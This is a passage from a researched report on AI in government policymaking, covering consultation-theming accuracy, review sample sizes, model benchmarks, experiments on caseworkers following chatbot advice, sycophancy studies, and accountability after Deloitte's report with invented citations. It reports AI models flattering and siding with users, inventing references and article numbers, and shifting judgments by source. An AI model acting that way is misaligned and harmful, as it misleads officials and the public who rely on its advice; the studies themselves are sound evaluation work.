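The system should produce a row for each reply with the reply's number, its themes and a supporting quotation. Ordinary software can catch invented quotations by checking that each one appears in the reply, but only a person can judge whether it supports the themes.

In Scotland, six reviewers checked Consult's themes and left them unchanged for 60 per cent of replies. The average F1 score was 0.76 out of 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found and the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. If a reviewer finds "higher rents" and "fraud" in a reply and Consult finds only "higher rents", the shares are 0.5 and 1, so F1 is 2 / (1/0.5 + 1/1), or about 0.67.

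A score of 0.76 is better than it looks, because people also disagree about themes. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes only 62 per cent of the time. But the Scottish reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own, so automation bias could have made them too ready to accept it. In a separate test that DSIT reports, Consult matched a senior adviser's themes 62 per cent of the time, while two human labellers matched them 70 to 73 per cent of the time. The labellers also made procedural errors, such as skipping a reply, in 29 of 1,200 cases.

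The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult because matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. On F1 scores, which are a fairer test, Consult still did better, with 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups compared with 0.74 between them.

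Consult's most worrying fault was that it missed arguments that were not on its list. In Scotland it used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed "No reason given", so the tool had recorded some people who gave an unexpected reason as having given none. Reviewers also used "Other" by mistake or for general negativity, so not every "Other" they added was a missed argument.

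Makinson and colleagues argue that such differences hardly affected the ranking of themes, which matters most for policy. But on the question they chose as an illustration, the top two themes swapped places. Consult counted 318 replies for one and 277 for the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329, so a minister who asked for the most common argument would have got a different answer depending on whose count was used.

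The head of analysis has to decide how many replies people will check. Suppose an error means that a reply has at least one wrong or missing theme. To estimate the error rate with 95 per cent confidence, the ministry first calculates

*n*₀ = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *e*²,

where *p* is the expected error rate and *e* is the margin. It then adjusts for the limited number of replies:

*n* = *n*₀ / (1 + (*n*₀ − 1) / 10,000).

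If the error rate is unknown, the safe choice for *p* is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 3 percentage points, *n*₀ is 1,067 and *n* is 965. The table below also gives the time needed at 23 seconds per reply, the median in Scotland.

| Margin of error | Replies to check | Time at 23 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 370 | 2.4 hours |
| ±3 points | 965 | 6.2 hours |
| ±2 points | 1,937 | 12.4 hours |
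| ±1 point | 4,900 | 31 hours |
| None (check everything) | 10,000 | 64 hours |

The real times would be longer, because almost a quarter of the Scottish checks took a minute or more and some reviewers should choose themes without seeing the system's answer. Even so, most ministries could manage the checks needed for a margin of 3 points. Checking all 50,000 water replies at the Scottish pace would have taken about 320 hours. Experts spent 22 hours on checks, enough for roughly 3,400 replies at that pace.

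A random sample is poor at finding errors that affect small groups. If 100 of the 10,000 replies come from disabled tenants, a sample of 965 will contain only about ten of those replies. The ministry should check extra replies from such groups and from the pile marked "No reason given". It should also decide in advance what error rate would make it redo the analysis, because a tired team with a deadline will be tempted to accept whatever rate it finds.

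### The note to the minister and the record

The note to the minister should give the main themes with their counts, typical quotations, the error rate and a description of who replied. The easiest mistake is to present the counts as an opinion poll. If 4,000 replies oppose the subsidy, this doesn't mean that 40 per cent of the public does. The note also shouldn't rank themes more precisely than the checks allow. If the top two are as close as they were in Scotland, it should call them about equally common. A rare argument can matter more than a popular one, for instance if one housing lawyer points out that the subsidy would disqualify some tenants from another benefit. A named official has to judge how much such arguments matter and sign the note.

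The ministry should then store the original replies, every version of the theme list, the instructions, the name and version of the model, its raw output, the reviewers' corrections and the final note. Keeping only the instructions isn't enough, because a model can give different answers to the same input, and the supplier may have withdrawn it by the time anyone asks how the note was produced. The records manager decides how long to keep the file, subject to any legal duty.

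### Testing a model before use

The ministry first has to choose a model, and public rankings are little help. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 staff of the City of Amsterdam for *From Values to Benchmarks*, and even technical staff struggled to say what a benchmark score meant for their work. The team therefore built a Dutch-language test for government use. A board of nine city experts helped choose what to measure, and 429 users of the city's chatbot answered a survey. The experts rated inclusion highest, while the users cared most about quality and factual accuracy. The final test covered factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data.

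To measure honesty, the team used 530 prompts that a model can't properly answer, for example because they contain a false premise or leave out necessary information. Language models generated the prompts from examples, and people checked, filtered and corrected them. The honesty score is the share of prompts where the model acknowledges the problem. Three other models judged this, and the team had compared their verdicts with human ones. None of the more than 30 models was best at everything. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, and the lowest honesty score, 0.14. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty. Mistral Small, an open model, scored 0.41 at about a tenth of GPT-4o's cost, though it was less accurate on facts. More expensive models were not clearly less biased.

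A model with a low honesty score may invent a reason for a vague consultation reply instead of marking it as unclear. But Samson and colleagues turned the models' reasoning modes off or down as far as possible, so GPT-5 might do better in normal use, and developers have since released newer models. The factuality questions were also machine translations from English. The team recommends using the results only to draw up a shortlist. The housing ministry should then try the shortlisted models on an old consultation that its staff have already analysed by hand.

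A Romanian study came closer to testing political advice. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six commercial models the content of 15 bills and asked them to write the official statement of reasons for each. They ran every model five times on every bill, which produced 450 texts. Another AI model then scored how closely each text matched the real statement. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6 out of 5, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0.

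The models did best on bills that followed a familiar pattern, such as those putting EU directives into national law, which averaged 4.53. They did worst on bills with particular local motives, such as one reserving money for a religious institution, which averaged 3.93. For bills of this second kind, they gave plausible reasons that were not the real ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was better at finding the right kinds of argument than at getting details correct, and it sometimes invented article numbers. Readers may miss such errors because the rest of the text looks competent.

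The gap between the two groups of models is less certain than it seems. The AI judge never gave a score below 3 and tended to favour longer texts, and the higher-scoring models wrote about twice as much. Five attempts at the same bill also provide less information than attempts at five different bills, so the effective sample is closer to 15 than to 450. More importantly, the study measured whether a model could reproduce the government's stated reasons. An adviser who did that perfectly would be useful for drafting but might never tell a minister that the bill was a bad idea.

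### The CRAFT principles

Ministries also need rules that cover more than one project. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes five principles for policymaking: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The table shows how far an auditor could check each principle as written, and what the housing ministry could add.

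| Principle | What it requires | Checkable as written? | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Choose the model's task, data and infrastructure deliberately, and stay able to work without it | Partly | A dated decision and a yearly exercise in sorting replies by hand |
| Rigour | Check output against original sources and test it with human expertise | Partly | A sample size and a maximum error rate |
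| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision the model contributes to | Yes | Proof that this person saw the results of the checks |
| Fairness | Identify who the model under-represents and use other sources to correct this | Hardly | A list of groups and a separate error rate for each |
| Transparency | Disclose where and how the model was used, in more detail if it affected the substance | Mostly | A standard form naming the model and each task |

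Of the principles, only accountability is already a procedure with a yes-or-no answer, because the file either names someone or it doesn't, though the person named may have signed without reading. Fairness is the hardest to check, since an official can always claim to have looked for missing groups and found none. The principles still help a ministry decide what procedures it needs, and their vague wording lets them apply to a small town as well as a national government. Fourie and colleagues follow their own rule on transparency by disclosing that a language model helped to collect and synthesise sources, criticise the text, draft the summary table and edit the final version, though they don't name the model.

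### Building, buying and retiring Redbox

A government that builds its own system may later have to replace it. The Incubator for AI developed Redbox to help officials search and summarise documents and draft briefings. Computing's *Cabinet Office trials AI chatbot for civil service* reported that the eventual aim was to give every civil servant access. There was good reason to build Redbox because, according to the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), its staff previously had no language model they could use with documents classified as official-sensitive.

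Because Redbox's code was open source, other departments could adapt it. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) recall in *From Redbox to DBT Assist* that the trade department had its own version running within a month in 2024. Redbox eventually reached more than 6,000 users across government, who sent 1.3 million messages. AlgorithmWatch reports that the consultancy Accenture helped build Redbox, while DSIT states that no outside supplier was involved.

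By October 2025 the government was winding Redbox down, and the Incubator for AI retired the code that December. Microsoft had made Copilot Chat free to many departments, often as part of software contracts they already had, so there was less reason to maintain a general chatbot. Ministers did not say that Redbox had failed. The Cabinet Office moved to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT for 2,500 staff. The US Air Force similarly closed its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, in favour of a Pentagon-wide system, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reports. Buying saved the British government the cost of competing with Microsoft and Google, but made it more dependent on them.

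The trade department kept its version, now called DBT Assist, and moved away from general chat. Officials choose tools for particular jobs, such as finding weak arguments and evidence in advice to ministers, and the system cites the specific pages of its sources. Specialised tools seem more likely to survive than general chatbots because suppliers have less reason to copy them, but they can still be closed. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (May 2026) reported that the government had also closed Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates. The department responsible had paused a strategy expected to cover when government should build its technology and when it should buy it.

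Consult was not closed, but officials can't rely on getting it soon. According to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the team can't currently take on new consultations and plans a wider release in 2027. Until then, a British ministry with 10,000 replies can join the waiting list, run the open-source code itself, or use existing methods, which can take months and cost up to £100,000.

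## Does AI advice improve officials' decisions?

Good AI advice makes people more accurate on questions with a known answer, although they often do worse than if they had copied the advice. In the most informative experiment, a nearly perfect chatbot raised the accuracy of caseworkers in Los Angeles by 27 percentage points. Yet a trial on past unemployment claims in Colorado found no average improvement. Neither study tested decisions like a minister's, where people disagree about the right answer. The evidence on such decisions comes mainly from members of the public making small choices online.

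### Caseworkers with good and bad chatbots

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, helps Americans on low incomes buy food. Its eligibility rules are complicated, and the nonprofit caseworkers who help people apply may also have to know a dozen other programmes. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 of these caseworkers between May and July 2025. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions based on real mistakes by state agencies. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status.

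A control group of 31 caseworkers worked without the chatbot, while the other 94 saw its suggestion beside every question. Language models had written the suggestions, but the researchers decided in advance who would see a correct or incorrect one. They created ten versions of the chatbot this way, ranging from 53 to 100 per cent accurate. The results therefore describe how people respond to advice of a given quality, and will still apply when better models appear.

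| Chatbot | Caseworkers | Average chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49.0% |
| Low quality (53–73% accurate) | 26 | 63% | 57.1% |
| Medium quality (80–93%) | 17 | 87% | 73.2% |
| High quality (96–100%) | 51 | 98% | 76.3% |

The control group scored 49 per cent, well above the 20 to 25 per cent expected from guessing, even though the caseworkers said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. Even the low-quality chatbots raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average.

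Individual wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy, though. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers were right 38 per cent of the time. A right suggestion raised this to 73 per cent, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 points. The drop was largest on easy questions, where a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds because many caseworkers who would have known the answer followed the chatbot instead.

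Even when the chatbot was always right, caseworkers did not follow much of its advice. On hard questions, they were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for unaided caseworkers, but they would have scored 100 per cent by accepting every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off in caseworkers' accuracy the "AI underreliance plateau". They consider it a bigger problem than the harm from wrong suggestions, at least if chatbots keep improving.

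The most likely reason for both problems is that caseworkers couldn't tell good advice from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not change significantly with its quality. Experience made little difference. Suggestions that quote the relevant rule might help, because caseworkers could check them. The team is now testing this.

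Real use would probably bring smaller gains, because caseworkers in the study did not have to write their own prompts and experts had picked the clearest right suggestions. The custom chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, answered 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly but only 76 per cent without the answer options. The advice did not save time, as caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with it and 38 without.

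The experiment also doesn't show whether this was automation bias in the strict sense, because no group received the same suggestions from a human colleague. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) made that comparison in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. People were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave equivalent advice. But in the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

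The researchers did not find selective adherence in the third experiment, on 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials wary. If so, the result may not hold in a country without a recent scandal. A reviewer who tends to reject only the advice that surprises her can catch some of a system's mistakes and still make its decisions less fair.

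### When does a human reviewer add accuracy?

A simple formula shows how good advice, bad advice and the official's own knowledge combine. Let *a* be the adviser's accuracy and *h* the official's accuracy without advice, and assume that her errors are independent of the adviser's. She follows a share *u* of the right advice and a share *w* of the wrong advice, and otherwise relies on her own answer. Then

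final accuracy = *a*[*u* + (1 − *u*)*h*] + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)*h*.

The first term covers cases where the advice is right, and the official is correct if she follows it or if she disregards it and reaches the same answer herself. The second covers cases where the advice is wrong, and she is correct only if she disregards it and reaches the right answer herself.

Suppose the adviser is 85 per cent accurate, like Nava's chatbot, and the official is right 49 per cent of the time alone, like the control group. She follows 80 per cent of the right advice and half of the wrong advice, and when she rejects advice, she is right 49 per cent of the time. She then receives right advice and decides correctly in 0.85 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.49) = 76.3 per cent of cases, and receives wrong advice but still decides correctly in 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.49 = 3.7 per cent. Her final accuracy is 80 per cent, which is 31 points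 higher than her accuracy alone but 5 points lower than the adviser's.

The reviewer adds accuracy to the adviser's own only if

(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)*h* > *a*(1 − *u*)(1 − *h*).

The left side is the share of cases where she corrects a wrong answer, and the right side is the share where she replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In the example, she corrects about 4 cases in 100 and makes about 9 wrong. Even if she rejected all the wrong advice, she would correct only about 7. If she rejected half of it, she could reject no more than about 8.5 per cent of the right advice and still break even.

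If the official can't tell right advice from wrong, *u* equals *w* and the condition becomes *h* > *a*, so her review helps only if she is more accurate than the adviser. A reviewer who can tell the difference can be useful even if she knows somewhat less than the adviser. The next table varies only how much the official knows, keeping the adviser's accuracy at 85 per cent and her habits as in the example.

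| Official's own accuracy | Accuracy with advice | Compared with official alone | Compared with adviser alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 80.0% | +31.0 | −5.0 |
| 60% | 82.7% | +22.7 | −2.3 |
| 70% | 85.2% | +15.2 | +0.2 |
| 80% | 87.6% | +7.6 | +2.6 |
| 90% | 90.1% | +0.1 | +5.1 |

With these habits, the official and the AI adviser together do better than either alone when the official's own accuracy is between about 69 and 90 per cent. Below that range she would do better to defer to the adviser, and above it the advice misleads her more than it helps.

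The Los Angeles caseworkers followed correct advice less often than the official in the example does. Judging by their scores on the 35 questions, they followed about 56 per cent of the correct suggestions and half of the wrong ones. With these shares, the formula predicts scores of 58, 70 and 76 per cent for the three chatbot groups, and the actual scores were 57, 73 and 76 per cent. It also predicts that each extra percentage point of chatbot accuracy adds only about half a point to the caseworker's. The gap between chatbot and caseworker would therefore widen as chatbots improve even if caseworkers followed advice at a steady rate and did not become more suspicious of very good chatbots. The actual scores flatten more than the formula predicts, but this could be chance because the middle group had only 17 caseworkers.

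The assumption that people and models make errors independently is too generous. Unaided caseworkers did worse on the 35 questions that had produced wrong suggestions than on the test as a whole, so people and models find some of the same questions hard. Allowing for this lowers the 80 per cent in the example by only about half a percentage point, but it would matter more for an official who had learned the subject from the model that now advises her.

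Requiring human review can thus reduce accuracy when the reviewer is much less accurate than the system. There may be other good reasons to keep the reviewer, such as having someone accountable for the decision. But a government that requires review to prevent mistakes should measure how often its reviewers correct the system's errors and how often they replace a right answer with a wrong one. The housing ministry could do this with 200 old rent-subsidy applications whose correct outcomes it already knows.

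### A trial on unemployment claims

When an American worker quits a job and claims unemployment benefit, an official called an adjudicator has to find out why they quit. If, for example, the worker mentions unsafe conditions and the employer denies them, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that suggests topics and drafts these questions. The Stanford-led team built it with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department, and trained it on the work of the department's most experienced staff.

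Eight adjudicators then wrote questions for real past claims, with the tool one week and without it the next. They produced 788 drafts. Members of the department's quality assurance team compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

The tool made almost no difference on average. It saved 4 seconds per draft, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without it. Adjudicators who used it asked slightly more questions, 4.3 on average compared with 3.8. On complicated claims, editing the instant draft used up the time it had saved.

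All eight nevertheless called the tool useful, and half believed it saved them time. If the department had relied on a satisfaction survey, it would probably have bought the tool. A before-and-after comparison would have supported the same choice. Reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts in 54 per cent of comparisons, and the questions officials had originally sent in 31 per cent. But they also preferred the questions written by the trial's control group, adjudicators working without AI, to the originals, by 56 per cent to 26. These adjudicators may have been better than average, had more time than usual, or taken more care because they knew they were being watched.

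Unlike the reviewer in the worked example, the adjudicators improved on the AI system's work. They left only 22 per cent of its drafts unedited and almost never discarded one, and the quality team clearly preferred the edited versions. The formula doesn't apply exactly, because a list of questions isn't simply right or wrong, but the result follows the same general pattern. The adjudicators were skilled and were reviewing the output of a small open model, so they had more to add than a caseworker checking an unfamiliar rule.

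The most hopeful result concerns the two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Their drafts were worse than their colleagues' without it and about as good with it. This may mean AI help can make decisions depend less on which official handles a claim. However, the researchers formed this group from answers the adjudicators gave after using the tool, and two people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The trial also did not measure whether better questions led to more correct benefits decisions. A newer model might produce drafts that need less editing.

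### Saving time and improving work

British evidence on office assistants also shows a gap between how useful a tool feels and what it achieves. In late 2024 about 20,000 officials took part in a government-wide trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can summarise meetings, draft emails and search documents. The Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that, by their own estimates, users saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

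The Department for Business and Trade published a closer and less favourable evaluation of its own Copilot pilot in the same year. Staff were mostly satisfied and reported saving time on written work, but the department found no robust evidence that this made them more productive. On the tasks evaluators observed, Copilot users produced slides faster but to a lower standard than colleagues without it, and analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately.

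The two results can both be true. An official may save 20 minutes on a summary but use the time for something of little value, or a colleague may spend as long correcting the summary. Neither exercise tested whether ministers received better advice. Usage figures are even less informative. AlgorithmWatch reports that Redbox handled 30,000 messages a week, or about five per user, in the summer before it closed, which suggests only that staff found it handy.

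### Does sycophancy distort decisions?

The clearest evidence that a sycophantic adviser does harm comes from personal disputes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts in which people had asked a Reddit forum whether they behaved badly and the community had said yes. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

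In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which endorsed the behaviour of half of them. Those it endorsed rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" than the others did and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and said they were more likely to return to that chatbot.

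In one of those two experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that a person had written it. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI, but sycophancy influenced them just as much. A disclosure rule that put the label "drafted with AI" on a minister's options paper might therefore lower her opinion of the paper without protecting her from its slant.

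*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from a broader experiment. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares, how much money to give a stranger and whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. Some of the chatbots were ordinary, while others were instructed to make participants feel confident in their leaning.

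The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning, and it flattered users in all 30 tasks. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking to it than people who had talked to no one. The gap between their average choices shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions, 82 per cent expected the gap to grow.

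This is probably because even a flattering chatbot mentions some things the user had not considered. A person who wants to give a stranger nothing hears mostly reasons to keep the money, but also one or two reasons to share it. This explanation is supported by the ordinary chatbot's effect on tasks with a correct answer, where it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it left them no further apart than having no chatbot did.

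These two papers disagree less than they appear to. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that disapproved, so their experiments can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann compared using a chatbot with not using one, and found that the benefit of its information outweighed the harm of its flattery. They also compared the ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one and, like Cheng and colleagues, found that extra sycophancy moved people towards their initial leaning. For a ministry that already uses AI, the useful comparison is between more and less sycophantic models, and both papers' results favour the less sycophantic.

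The studies by Cheng and by Conlon and Schwardmann differ on whether the market will correct sycophancy. Cheng's participants preferred agreement to disapproval, which gives developers a reason to make chatbots agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like the current level of flattery but dislike more of it, in which case sycophancy would persist without getting worse. The 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann checked had similar levels of sycophancy on average, with no clear upward trend.

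The topic of the advice probably matters too. People discussing their own quarrel have a self-image to defend, while someone choosing how to split three dollars with a stranger has little at stake. A minister deciding whether to abandon a subsidy she promised at an election seems closer to the person with the quarrel.

### Other errors of judgement

Decision-makers also make mistakes unrelated to flattery, and AI advice can reduce some of them. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT, 2025) gave 3,793 British and American adults scenarios designed to produce well-known biases. Some participants had no chatbot, some could consult one, and some had to send one at least one message before answering.

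One scenario tested the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to stick with something because one has already paid for it. Participants had booked a hotel meeting room and then learned of a better room that was free. Without a chatbot, people were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel room if they had made a large non-refundable payment than if they had made a small one. Among those who had to consult the chatbot, the difference was 16 points. Governments often show the same bias when they cite the money already spent on a failing computer system as a reason to spend more.

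The chatbot also reduced people's tendency to judge a choice by its result. In one scenario, a taxi driver took the route that was late less often, but hit traffic and made a passenger miss a flight. This bad luck increased the share of people who would switch to the worse route next time by 32 percentage points in the group without AI and by 10 points in the group that had to consult the chatbot.

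In another scenario, the chatbot introduced a bias. Participants chose between magazine subscriptions, and some saw a "decoy", a bad offer meant to make the most expensive subscription look like a bargain. People without AI ignored the decoy. The chatbot correctly identified it as a sales trick but still recommended the expensive subscription, and this influenced the people who had to consult it. Its explanation sounded expert, which would make the bad advice harder for an official to spot.

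Two details limit what a ministry can conclude from this. About 30 per cent of those who had to use the chatbot dropped out before the end, compared with 6 per cent of the group without it, so the people who finished may have differed between the groups. And when BIT removed the chatbot and tested two of the biases again, its former users did no better than anyone else, so the good advice they had received had not taught them to make better decisions without it.

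### How much of this applies to ministers?

Whether AI advice helps depends on which part of a decision it covers. The housing ministry's rent subsidy raises several kinds of question. Officials can look up or calculate how many tenants qualify, so the caseworker results should carry over fairly well to that question. But nobody will know for years whether landlords will raise rents, and even then economists may disagree about how much of any rise the subsidy caused. Officials can hardly learn from experience when to trust a system if they never find out whether its forecasts were right.

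Whether tenants should get the money ahead of hospitals is a question of priorities. The formula doesn't apply, because *a* and *h* have no meaning without a right answer. AI advice might still help by drawing attention to a neglected group or a cheaper option, but researchers can't score the result in an experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann had this problem in the tasks that depended on personal preferences. Participants' confidence that they had chosen well rose by 0.12 standard deviations, but there was no way to know whether they had. A drop in polarisation doesn't prove that decisions improved either, because two ministers with opposite views may both move towards the middle when one of them was right.

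Ministers also use chatbots differently from people in experiments. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day using AI chatbots, mainly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot his ideas, asks for two or three more and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. This reply makes his use hard to study, though it must affect how he thinks about his job.

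Long conversations like these could be riskier than the short ones in the experiments. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who did not work on the Cheng study, said in the Scientific American article *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone interacts with a model. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that frequent AI users moved away from their initial leanings more than other people did. Nobody has run a controlled test on politicians who discuss the same subject with a chatbot for months.

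Many ministers will never see the conversation with the AI, because an official has it for them. Some of the prompting guidance that AlgorithmWatch reviewed encourages officials to say which minister the briefing is for, but in its own tests, changing the politician's name sometimes reversed a model's judgement of the evidence. Those tests measured only what the models wrote, so they don't show that any decision changed. But hearing a few opposing considerations, which probably protected users in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, is a weaker safeguard here, because the official may cut those considerations to fit the briefing on one page. The minister would also not know that the recommendation might have been different if the prompt had named another politician.

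Ministers have protections that an online participant lacks. A finance ministry will challenge the cost of a rent subsidy, lawyers will check whether it is legal, and the opposition will look for people it leaves out. These checks are less useful if the finance ministry's objections and the housing ministry's reply come from the same model, because each ministry is then less likely to catch what the other missed.

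A government could test the effect of AI advice with little effort. Before reading a briefing, a minister or senior official could write down which option she favours and what she expects to result from it, such as how much rents will rise in two years. The ministry could then choose at random which briefings include AI analysis. It would see whether the analysis changed minds and, eventually, whether it improved the forecasts. A clear result would require many decisions, so it would be better to start with junior ministers and directors, who make far more of them than a cabinet does.

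## Who is answerable when AI advice is wrong?

A minister who adopts bad advice from an AI system answers for it to parliament, just as she would if an official had written it. A consultancy that sells such advice answers to its client. But both may be unable to explain what went wrong. Governments seldom record what an AI system contributed to a policy paper. Most rules on government AI cover decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a benefit, but not advice on policy.

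### Many hands, responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible. Neither blaming only the person at the top nor blaming everyone equally accounts for the different choices each person made. Thompson proposed asking whether each official's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused her. He thought individuals in a large organisation could still be held responsible, though it takes work to trace who is responsible for what.

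In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. When a machine learns, neither its makers nor its operators can fully predict what it will do. He concluded that for some outcomes there is nobody we can fairly blame.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a different failure, in which the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame despite having little control. She argued that this can protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and pilots with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions suddenly had to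 take over.

### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises welfare recipients who miss their job-search obligations. DEWR published Deloitte's 237-page report in July 2025.

Christopher Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), he noticed a reference to a book whose title was outside the field of its supposed author, Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university. He had never heard of the book and immediately suspected that AI had invented it. The department learned of the problem on 22 August from a journalist, whose list of errors appears in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*. Deloitte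 had cited two nonexistent books attributed to Crawford, one of them on five pages. It had given a real article the wrong title and cited it to support a point about modular software, although the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use specific AI tools to analyse computer code. On 2 September, Deloitte told the finance department that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, objected that the firm had never told her department that AI was the cause. Deloitte admitted that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

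Rishniw demanded that Deloitte refund the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed. Newsday (2025) reported a total fee of A$440,000, so the refund was about 22 per cent and taxpayers paid the rest. Senator Barbara Pocock of the Greens thought Deloitte should return the whole fee.

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review, after which the firm corrected the report and stood by its findings. Rudge disagreed. PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report* quotes him as saying that "you cannot trust the recommendations" when the report rests on a flawed and originally undisclosed method. The released letters don't show that AI produced the recommendations. But if Deloitte could remove or replace the sources without changing any finding, those sources had not been supporting the findings.

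Several people did not have to answer for the errors, at least in the released correspondence. The names of the Deloitte staff are blacked out, and the minister does not appear. Nobody questions the supplier of the AI model, or asks DEWR's officials why they published the report without noticing that some of its sources did not exist. Deloitte's closing letter mentions adding a note on the code analysis that DEWR had approved, but not one on the AI-generated citations that caused the problem.

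Thompson's account fits this case best. Someone at Deloitte ran the citations through an AI tool, colleagues presumably reviewed the report, and officials accepted it. Each could assume that someone else had checked the footnotes. By Thompson's test, several of them remain responsible, because looking up a book takes a minute and nothing forced them to skip that check. But the public can't apply the test to particular people without knowing who did what.

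The responsibility gap is smaller here because, although nobody could have predicted that the tool would invent that particular book, it was common knowledge by 2025 that language models invent references. Matthias's argument is stronger for errors of judgement that leave no false statement behind. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to rate an argument for nuclear power and changed only its supposed source. The model gave it 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, on the grounds that an anti-nuclear group was unlikely to have made it. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it had convinced an opponent. An official who had never seen this behaviour could hardly guard against it, although the supplier could test for it.

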